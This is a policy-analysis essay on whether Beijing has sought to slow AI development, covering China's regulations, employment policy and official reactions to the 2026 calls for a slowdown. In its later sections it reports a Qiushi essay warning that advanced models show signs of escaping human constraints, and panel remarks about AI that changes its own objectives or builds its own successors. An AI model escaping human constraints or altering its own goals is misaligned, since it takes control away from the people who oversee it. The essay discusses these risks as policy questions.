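On a broad reading, the second kind could include any powerful language model, even an unreleased one. The rules therefore cover some of the work that the Interim Measures exempt. They are still a weak constraint on development, because the committee belongs to the institution whose work it reviews, and a project can skip the outside examination if it has already completed a filing that included an ethics review. Each of the three categories is also tied to a particular harm, which is consistent with ordinary caution.

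Worry about more extreme dangers has also grown. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi warned that AI could bring unprecedented risks. Around the time of R1's release, 16 Chinese companies made safety commitments much like those international companies made in Seoul in 2024. Singer reports in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that expert groups convened by TC260 have studied how terrorists might misuse open-weight models and how a model might help a novice build a biological weapon. These studies suggest that officials may still be interested in such dangers, even though TC260's passage on them disappeared from the 2025 filing standard. So far the concern has led to studies and voluntary commitments, but no limit on how powerful a model a company may train.

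### Passports, investors and headhunters

The controls that affected developers most directly were never published. In mid-2025, Singer and Sheehan summarized reports that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders and had told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees had reportedly handed in their passports because they knew information that might count as state secrets. The authorities also told leading AI researchers at other organizations to avoid traveling to the United States.

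These restrictions could slow development. Researchers who can't travel learn less from colleagues abroad, and a company that can't freely meet investors may raise money later or on worse terms. Engineers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, so a ban on recruiting from DeepSeek might hold back its Chinese rivals.

But the same ban helps DeepSeek keep the team that built R1, and officials who wanted slower progress would have welcomed that team's breakup. Officials seem to have wanted to stop knowledge and ownership from leaving the country. If so, they would be pleased to see DeepSeek advance as fast as possible within China. The screening has not cut the company off from capital either, since it was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026.

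### The AI law that keeps not arriving

The State Council's legislative plan for 2023 included a comprehensive AI law. According to Singer and Sheehan, the government put it off during the push to catch up with American companies and instead extended its existing rules piece by piece. On November 4, 2026, Caixin reported that China still had no national law dedicated to AI.

A government trying to slow its AI laboratories would have had good reason to pass a statute quickly. The CAC's rules can regulate public services, but Chinese law does not let a ministry create a new license through its own rules, and it limits the penalties a ministry can set. A statute could create a license and set heavier penalties. It could, for instance, require permission for large training runs and bind every ministry to enforce that requirement. Beijing went three years without passing such a statute, which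 counts against a deliberate slowdown of development.

It is only moderate evidence, though, because comprehensive laws take years everywhere and Chinese ministries compete fiercely over who controls AI. The delay also did little to weaken the CAC's control, since it could already hold back a chatbot through the filing process.

Angela Zhang offers a more general explanation in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), which collects expert comments on the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's main planning document for 2026 to 2030. The plan endorses what it calls "trigger-based regulation," in which officials let a technology spread and step in once a concrete danger appears. Zhang says the state often postpones sweeping laws until problems are highly visible and politically important, and that it has done so with generative AI. If she is right, the missing law reflects a preference for growth. But one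 could argue that a clear statute would have helped companies more than a filing procedure whose details kept changing.

The revival of AI legislation began well before it made headlines in November 2026. In March, Justice Minister He Rong said the government would speed up its study of AI legislation that year. On July 31 the NDRC promised to accelerate the AI law, according to Sina, and in October scholars at Zhejiang University proposed a draft. On November 3 the NDRC official Wang Ruomeng told reporters that China would speed up "fundamental and comprehensive" AI legislation. An essay in the Party journal Qiushi that month warned of AI escaping human control, but that warning can't by itself explain the revival, which was already under way in March.

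Wang's remarks, reported at length in National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026), included both stricter safety requirements and measures to ease the burden on companies. Wang promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI and said that safety should be part of research as well as use. A law written that way could cover laboratories far more clearly than the Interim Measures do. Companies would have to disclose risks and report safety incidents themselves. But Wang also promised transition periods, predictable requirements, lower compliance costs and more "regulatory sandboxes," in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. Agencies would recognize one another's regulatory findings, and officials would periodically review the rules and change those that no longer fit.

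The second half of that list makes little sense for a government that wants to slow companies down. It looks more like an economic planner's attempt to make regulation cheaper. The text of the law, especially whether it keeps the research exemption, will be better evidence than any press conference.

### Robotaxis and rice bowls

If China has recently meant to slow AI, the most likely motive is fear that AI will put people out of work, rather than censorship.

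In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Sheehan asked roughly a dozen people who influence Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks. The risk to jobs rose from sixth to second, just behind misinformation and far ahead of the other five. He calls the surveys very unscientific, but he found the same change in official documents. The government referred blandly to AI changing "traditional views on employment" in a 2024 safety framework, but predicted a significant decline in demand for traditional labor in its September 2025 successor.

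Several of Sheehan's contacts independently named the same turning point, a dispute over driverless taxis in Wuhan. In June 2024, while Baidu was expanding its robotaxi service in the city, a taxi company there published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, a Chinese expression for taking away their livelihoods. One of Baidu's robotaxis hit a pedestrian soon afterward, and the argument spread across Chinese social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralyzed the service by ordering robotaxis and canceling at the last minute, but he could find no record of it.

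Officials acted on these worries. Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*, reports that for several months in late 2024 the authorities stopped approving new vehicles or expansion to other cities for Baidu's service. An industry representative also told her that Meituan, China's largest food delivery company, had limited its autonomous delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect couriers.

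The Wuhan freeze is the clearest case so far of officials holding back an AI product partly to protect jobs, though the accident may also have contributed, and the Meituan story comes from one unnamed person. The freeze didn't last. According to Zhang, robotaxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities by March 2026, while authorities in the United States had allowed commercial services in only six American cities.

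### Can a company fire someone because of AI?

Chinese labor law lets an employer end a contract after a major change in the "objective circumstances" behind it. Companies that replaced workers with AI have tried to use this clause, and they have lost cases in Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Beijing.

The legal commentator Zhang Ying (2026), in *人工智能就业风险审查* ("Reviewing AI's Employment Risks"), describes all three cases. In Hangzhou, a financial technology company told a supervisor who checked the quality of AI output that he would move to an ordinary job, with his monthly pay cut from 25,000 yuan to 15,000, and dismissed him when he refused. It later admitted that AI could now do the checking. The court held that adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not a change in objective circumstances, and awarded him more than 260,000 yuan (about $39,000). The Guangzhou court noted that a company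 that had replaced a graphic designer still employed other designers and had offered no training in working with AI. The Beijing dispute involved a worker who collected map data. Scanlon describes what appears to be the same case as a court judgment, but Sheehan and Zhang Ying both say it was an arbitration. The city's labor bureau publicized it as a model for others.

Sheehan guesses that the authorities see such rulings as "a useful source of friction to slow down the transition." If so, this is a fairly clear case of intended slowing, because the friction is useful only if companies replace people later than they otherwise would.

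The friction is small. The Hangzhou award was worth a little over ten months of the man's old salary, so an employer with cheap software could recover the money within a year. A company can also avoid the problem by giving another reason for the dismissal, such as poor performance. Zhang Ying points to a larger gap. If three people using AI can do the work of ten, the job still exists, and a court that asks whether the position has vanished may find nothing wrong when the employer dismisses the other seven. Employers who honestly say that AI replaced someone are then the most likely to lose in court.

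Large payments to people displaced by AI might make it less necessary to slow AI down, but Xi has warned against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism," and Sheehan doubts that he would support them. The economist Cai Fang has proposed exploring a universal basic income. If Beijing keeps rejecting such measures, it has fewer ways to protect workers without slowing AI.

### An order to manage the pace

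In January 2026 the labor ministry promised an official document on AI and employment, according to *China to Unveil Policy to Address AI's Impact on Jobs* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026). In June China released a five-year employment plan that gave priority to stable jobs in labor-intensive industries, according to *China unveils 'employment-first' plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* (Huang). On October 23 the State Council's General Office published the promised document, *Opinions on Adapting to the Development of AI and Helping to Build an Employment-Friendly Model of Development* (2026), known as Opinion No. 29.

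One sentence in the guidelines goes further than anything in the Interim Measures. As Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) translates it, officials should carefully manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of AI in labor-intensive industries to limit the effect on workers. The instruction can achieve this only by changing how much these industries use AI. It is therefore a deliberate slowdown by this report's definition, though only of the use of AI in certain workplaces.

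The Opinion also encourages companies to create an "unemployment buffer period," with advance notice and help finding other work. If a project needs market-access review and could cause large job losses, reviewers must assess the employment risk at the same time.

That last clause could become an obstacle if officials begin to refuse projects. Zhang Ying points out that the document does not yet define a large job loss, prescribe a method of assessment or set any penalty. She expects ministries and local governments to turn parts of it into enforceable duties within a year or two. There is some precedent for this, since labeling began as a vague requirement that nobody really enforced. A voluntary national standard also already contains guidance on assessing a generative AI product's effect on jobs.

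Most of the Opinion, however, promotes AI. It calls for implementing AI Plus more deeply, directs state investment funds toward AI companies and supports open-source projects. Its first instruction on displacement is to introduce AI where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. Yicai reports that Wang made the same point on November 3, naming mining, work at heights and emergency rescue.

So the policy may affect which industries adopt AI first more than how fast AI spreads overall. If a robot maker sells to mines this year and to parcel depots later, couriers have more time before the robots arrive, but the company sells just as many. Total adoption would slow only if the favored uses were too few or too difficult to replace the sales companies would have made elsewhere.

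The government can still steer much of China's AI adoption. At the end of 2025, a little more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Scanlon sees a conflict between protecting jobs and the AI Plus target, which she describes as 70% adoption across key sectors by 2027. But the State Council's text applies that figure to new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications, so consumer purchases such as phones can count toward it.

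Retraining alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The retailer JD.com plans to send 700,000 manual workers to vocational colleges to learn to maintain the robots that may replace them, but Zhang Ying estimates the number of maintenance jobs at about 10,000, or one for every 70 trainees. Officials therefore have a reason to want more time. In Beijing Daily's *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026) ("Guarding Against a Huge Short-Term Shock to the Labor Market"), the economist Zhang Jie says that workers could adapt if technology and industry changed gradually, and that the state's ability to regulate the pace of AI is one of China's advantages.

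### What slower adoption does to the race

The race argument concerns the most capable models, and Opinion No. 29 sets no limit on training them, on research or on computing power. If a delivery company keeps its couriers, for example, that does not reduce the number of chips available to DeepSeek.

Restricting deployment can slow development indirectly. Developers earn less if businesses buy less AI, which matters in a market where customers are already reluctant to pay. Driverless-car companies also improve their software with data from the road, so a freeze on robotaxi deployment partly halts development too. Developers of language models depend much less on being allowed to replace workers in labor-intensive industries, because they can learn from hundreds of millions of ordinary users and from customers in offices and abroad.

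China could also do the reverse, slowing its laboratories while spreading existing models as widely as possible. That would matter far more to an American worried about losing the race, but nothing in the employment policy suggests China is doing it. Singer thinks rapid adoption could cause unrest if it succeeds too well. That warning is also about AI in schools and workplaces, so an official who accepted it could delay the use of robots and still want China to have the best model in the world.

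### Is the Five-Year Plan cautious?

Some readers found the same caution in the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026. Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, calls the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued," given how well Chinese models are doing. Sheehan quotes the plan's call to "comprehensively address" the effect of AI and other new technologies on employment.

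The rest of the plan makes Chen's description hard to accept. In DigiChina's collection, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan, and finds that "point after point" calls for officials to accelerate something. These repeated calls for speed are better evidence of the plan's tone than the word count, which could have risen simply because AI became famous. Paul Triolo notes that the plan supports very large computing clusters and cheaper computing for small companies, and even proposes exploring artificial general intelligence.

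The plan asks for the "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure, which means local governments can no longer build data centers wherever they please. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains this as an attempt to get more out of scarce chips, because many local projects ignored demand and the capacity of the power grid. The clause might look like restraint out of context, but fewer badly planned data centers would leave more chips for companies able to use them.

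The writer Johanna Costigan observes that Chinese officials rarely discuss artificial general intelligence and direct companies toward present uses of AI. This is more plausible evidence of an intent to slow AI development. But officials can say little about a distant goal without wanting to delay it, and focusing on useful applications is a sensible way for a country short of chips to compete.

### Confident leaders, weak economy

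Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels strong. The years since R1 don't test this thesis cleanly, because confidence in Chinese AI recovered while the economy stayed weak. Scanlon reports that youth unemployment was 18.9% in August 2025 and still 16.9% the following March.

| Control | Began before R1? | Reaches model development? | Fit with the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
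| Labeling rules | Yes, in 2021 | No | Weak: the timing is partly coincidence |
| Restrictions around DeepSeek | No | Yes, with mixed effects | Good: success itself attracted the control |
| AI ethics review | Yes, as a science ministry project | Yes, lightly | Unclear |
| Human-like AI rules | No | Hardly | Possible, but a specific harm explains them too |
| Revival of the AI law | Planned in 2023 | Perhaps, depending on the text | Fair on timing, weaker on content |
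| Limits on replacing workers | Yes, after Wuhan in 2024 | No | Poor |

DeepSeek is the best example supporting the thesis. Officials had little reason to collect its engineers' passports when it was an obscure startup, but they reportedly did so once it became important. The government also plans digital identity cards that would give companies less information about their users and the state more.

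Elsewhere, the new confidence led to little of the expected tightening. The CAC cleared chatbots faster in 2025 and faster still in 2026, and investment in AI rose steeply. The authorities had halted Ant Group's listing in 2020, but they let the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax go public. Singer and Sheehan can answer that a weak economy held leaders back, and they may be right. But they would then be attributing tightening to confidence and leniency to the economy, so no event in this period could have refuted their thesis.

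Jobs are a harder problem for their account, in which a weak economy makes Beijing loosen its controls because it needs growth. With AI at work, a weak labor market made officials more restrictive because they feared job losses. The change also began with an angry letter and a traffic accident in the summer of 2024, when leaders still thought China was behind. The rival explanation, that Chinese regulators respond to incidents, fits these events at least as well.

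The CAC and the NDRC may even have swapped roles. Sheehan has heard that top leaders made the NDRC the coordinator of AI policy in late 2023 because they did not want to leave it to the CAC, a content regulator, and that the CAC has since become much more accommodating. Meanwhile, the NDRC, which is responsible for economic growth, is said to be increasingly worried about employment. He Lifeng, the vice premier who used to run the NDRC, reportedly commissioned a study of the issue, though Sheehan warns that this is a rumor.

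A strong economic recovery would distinguish between the two explanations. If leaders tighten control when they are confident and the economy is growing, a recovery should make them stricter with AI companies, as they were in 2020. If officials are now cautious because they fear job losses, a recovery should lead them to let employers adopt AI faster once people can easily find other work.

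## Autumn 2026: Beijing's response to calls for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging AI developers to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk made similar calls the same weekend. Amodei also wanted the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

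China was bound to dislike the proposal, because accepting it would have meant developing AI more slowly, with fewer chips, and staying behind the United States. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could while keeping the American lead.

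### The Foreign Ministry's reply

Two days later, Reuters asked the Foreign Ministry about the calls. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied briefly that everyone should promote "open and inclusive" AI and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, but he did not say whether AI should slow down (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, 2026).

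Reuters had also mentioned Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security, so Guo may have been referring to that claim when he spoke of fear-mongering. Some of his wording was routine. In June, three months before the calls, a spokeswoman had said that AI should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

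Later accounts made the reply sound more definite. In *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, Faisal (2026) writes that the ministry dismissed the proposals as fearmongering designed to preserve American supremacy, but Guo did not mention supremacy. According to Stan, the commerce ministry made the harsher official remark that Amodei's essay was further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI."

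Even an outright refusal would have been weak evidence of what Beijing wanted, because a government quietly slowing its own AI might still reject a rival's proposal to slow down. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said that China "does not need U.S. permission to accelerate or decelerate its AI investments."

Rejecting Amodei's terms is only weak evidence that Beijing does not want to slow AI development. An illustrative calculation starts with a 50% probability that it does. It assumes that a government eager to press ahead would reject the terms with a probability of 0.95, and that one wanting a slowdown would reject them with a probability of 0.8 because of the chip controls. A refusal then lowers the probability that Beijing wants a slowdown from 50% to about 46%. If the United States had instead offered equal limits and no new chip controls, a government that wanted a slowdown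 might have refused with a probability of only 0.3. A refusal of that offer would have lowered the figure to about 24%, assuming an eager government would still have refused with a probability of 0.95.

Another announcement Guo made at the same press conference is somewhat better evidence. Xi had just attended a summit in New Delhi of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, where he proposed an initiative on open-source AI and said China would set up an AI open-source community for the group. Beijing risked nothing with Guo's remark about fear-mongering, but Xi would lose some credibility with other governments if he went back on this offer. The offer doesn't commit China to building more powerful models, since Chinese companies could share the ones they already have. Still, it would be odd for a leader who wanted AI to advance more slowly to make it, because it would help more people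 build on Chinese models.

### The state press and containment

The Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, treated the calls as an attempt to hold China back. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who argued that American executives who wanted to slow down and American politicians who refused to both wanted to contain China. One of them, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, said that a leader whose advantage is shrinking will naturally want "everyone else to slow down."

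Xiang Ligang, another telecom commentator, pointed out in the Global Times that Amodei's essay accepted that pacing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, while Amodei also asked Washington to restrict China's chips, computing power and models. That is a reasonable objection to Amodei's terms, but it doesn't address whether a slowdown on fair terms would make both countries safer.

Ma also predicted that "no company will actually slow down." On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Altman wrote that OpenAI had also slowed some work, "at a real competitive cost." These delays were short, and outsiders can't easily check what either company would otherwise have done. But they are evidence against the view that the calls were meant only for others.

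State media had been more open to a slowdown before American executives began calling for one. In February, China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences whose headline continued "Better slow than sorry." The interviewer was a commentator for the People's Daily. A single interview doesn't establish government policy, and Zeng was discussing superintelligence, not the chatbots and models that Chinese companies sell today. But the editors were evidently free to publish a case for going slowly, so the hostility in September probably had a lot to do with who was calling for a slowdown and on what terms.

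### Gao Wen's exception

Chinese scientists gave a more detailed answer on December 2, at a forum that three universities organized in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He opposed holding AI back with restrictions "simply because of one concern or another." Faisal quotes these remarks from a South China Morning Post report published the next day.

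Gao is closer to policymaking than the commentators in the Global Times, but he was speaking for himself. Xinhua, the official news agency, did not treat his remark as a policy announcement. Its report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026), mentions neither Gao nor a slowdown, and quotes university leaders on turning principles of AI governance into clear laws and practical standards. Gao also risked little by praising development, which is already national policy, and as the head of a research laboratory he has an interest in keeping research free of restrictions.

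Gao did allow an exception, saying that restrictions should apply only to systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. Those are close to the systems that worry Amodei. Much of the discussion in Hong Kong was about AI that builds its own successors, and the panelists agreed that the industry was already having to deal with it. If developers expect their next models to have such abilities, Gao's exception could cover a large part of frontier research.

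Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the panel, warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. If he is right, a rule that applies only to dangerous systems may take effect too late, and regulators would have to restrict some models before anyone knew whether they were dangerous. Xue's warning is better evidence of his own views than Gao's slogan is of Gao's, because it went against the mood of the panel.

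Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should determine the pace of AI, rather than a few chief executives. He suggested regulating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and plenty of room for innovation. But aviation regulators make manufacturers prove that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers, which can take years. A similar requirement for AI could delay new models considerably, even if its supporters didn't describe it as a slowdown.

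The two sides also differ less in practice than in what they say. Amodei now proposes that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new AI capabilities. Chinese companies already wait two to five months for the CAC to review a new chatbot, though officials mostly check for forbidden content.

### Skeptics in companies and universities

In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) find that people in Chinese technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, are skeptical of a slowdown but don't reject it outright. That matters for any future negotiation, since better terms or new evidence of danger might persuade a skeptic.

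Some reactions were far more hostile. Shengyu Liu, an engineer at DeepSeek, compared Anthropic achieving advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu wants frontier AI to be open and cheap, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. On this view, an agreement that let the leading American companies set the pace would itself be dangerous.

Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to keep going. The economist Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as "fast followers" that can use American work on alignment and security instead of solving those problems themselves. If so, an American pause would give them time to catch up and produce safety research they could copy. It might also slow them a little, because they would have fewer new American models to copy.

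In May, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a closed meeting that the company was devoted to building artificial general intelligence, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson describes. His remarks are evidence of DeepSeek's aims but not of the government's. They are better evidence than a press release would be because Liang wasn't speaking to a foreign audience, although founders have an obvious reason to sound ambitious in front of investors.

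Paul Triolo says that Chinese safety researchers take cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control seriously, but that the Chinese public seldom discusses AI as a threat to human existence. Sheehan told Thompson that people in American debates treat each new result as a clue to whether general intelligence is near, while China's leaders have not started from the conclusion that it is. A government that doesn't expect machines to surpass people soon has little reason to slow development to gain time.

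### Warnings for officials at home

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long article in the CAC's magazine on the dangers of AI. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reports no sign that anyone coordinated the timing. Chen's readers were mainly Chinese officials, who may have to act on what he writes, so the article is a better guide to policy than an answer to a foreign reporter.

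JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) lists six risks that China's minister of state security sees in AI development. The first is that hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumors cheaply and threaten China's political system and ideology. The other five are more powerful cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign restrictions on technology, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare, and the list does not include AI escaping human control.

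Slowing Chinese AI would do little to reduce most of these dangers and could make some of them worse. Chen's examples of AI that makes cyberattacks easier are two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A minister who fears attacks by foreign AI will probably want better Chinese AI to defend against them. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen accordingly called for more research into chips and software, a monitoring platform, tighter security reviews and faster legislation. In David Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen describes AI as a strategic industry, with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline.

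Chen risks little by issuing warnings like these, because his ministry gains influence when the government takes threats seriously. He also risks little by praising innovation, since that follows Xi's words. He did not ask for slower progress, which is the most informative thing about the article because he was writing for officials and had strong institutional reasons to stress danger. But he wanted the new laws to cover research and development as well as applications, which could eventually restrict laboratories.

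In November the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further with an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence" (November 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on such risks to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

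The Qiushi essay is the best evidence from the autumn that at least part of the Party takes the danger seriously. Officials read Qiushi, a leading Party journal, to learn how the Party thinks about a subject, so its editors have reason to be careful with alarming claims. The essay's warning, printed two months after Guo complained of fear-mongering, is much like those of the American executives, so it is now harder for Beijing to dismiss such warnings as a trick.

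Unlike most of the risks Chen raised, this one would apply to Chinese models as much as American ones, so slowing down in China could reduce it. Yet the essay did not call for that. The author may have thought that better rules would be enough, or that China would gain nothing by slowing down alone. Publishing the essay may also have been a way to prepare officials for the planned AI law or for talks with other countries. A warning like this is evidence of worry, but not of an intention to slow down unless it leads to a limit on training.

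### "Joint guardrails"

Before Xi's state visit to the United States in September, Triolo said Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of frontier models. But Triolo thought an agreement was far off, because the two governments had not settled basic questions, such as which models to test and how. George Chen expected the two sides to discuss a promise not to weaponize AI and ways to keep it from terrorists and criminals. When Guo announced the visit on September 21, he spoke of strengthening dialogue and managing differences but did not mention AI (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 21, 2026*, 2026).

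After Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, the American account referred to "joint guardrails." The phrase may not have meant restraint, since Trump had used the same word in September for an alternative to slowing down. When asked that month whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, he talked about putting guardrails in place and keeping America's lead. He also wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

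Each government also writes its own account of such meetings and may emphasize what suits it. The American phrase therefore commits Beijing to little unless the Chinese record contains a similar promise. Even then, the two countries could agree to keep AI away from terrorists, or to keep humans in charge of weapons, without slowing the training of any model. A promise to limit the computing power used in training, with inspectors to check it, would be much stronger evidence that Beijing was willing to slow down, because China would have to give something up to keep it.

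### From 2026 back to 2023

None of these statements is good evidence of why regulators wrote the Interim Measures, which neither the Foreign Ministry nor the Ministry of State Security signed. In summer 2023, Chinese companies were still waiting to open their first chatbots to the public, and officials were mostly worried about the content those chatbots might produce. By autumn 2026, hundreds of millions of people in China were using AI, and Chinese experts were debating self-improving AI. Leaders could have wanted a slowdown in 2023 and changed their minds when DeepSeek succeeded, or they may not have considered one until models became more dangerous.

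Chen's list suggests some continuity. Three years after the CAC made companies responsible for their chatbots' political content, the minister of state security still listed political rumors first among the dangers of AI. This is slight evidence that the original rules were meant to control content, but a state security minister would probably list political threats first in any year.
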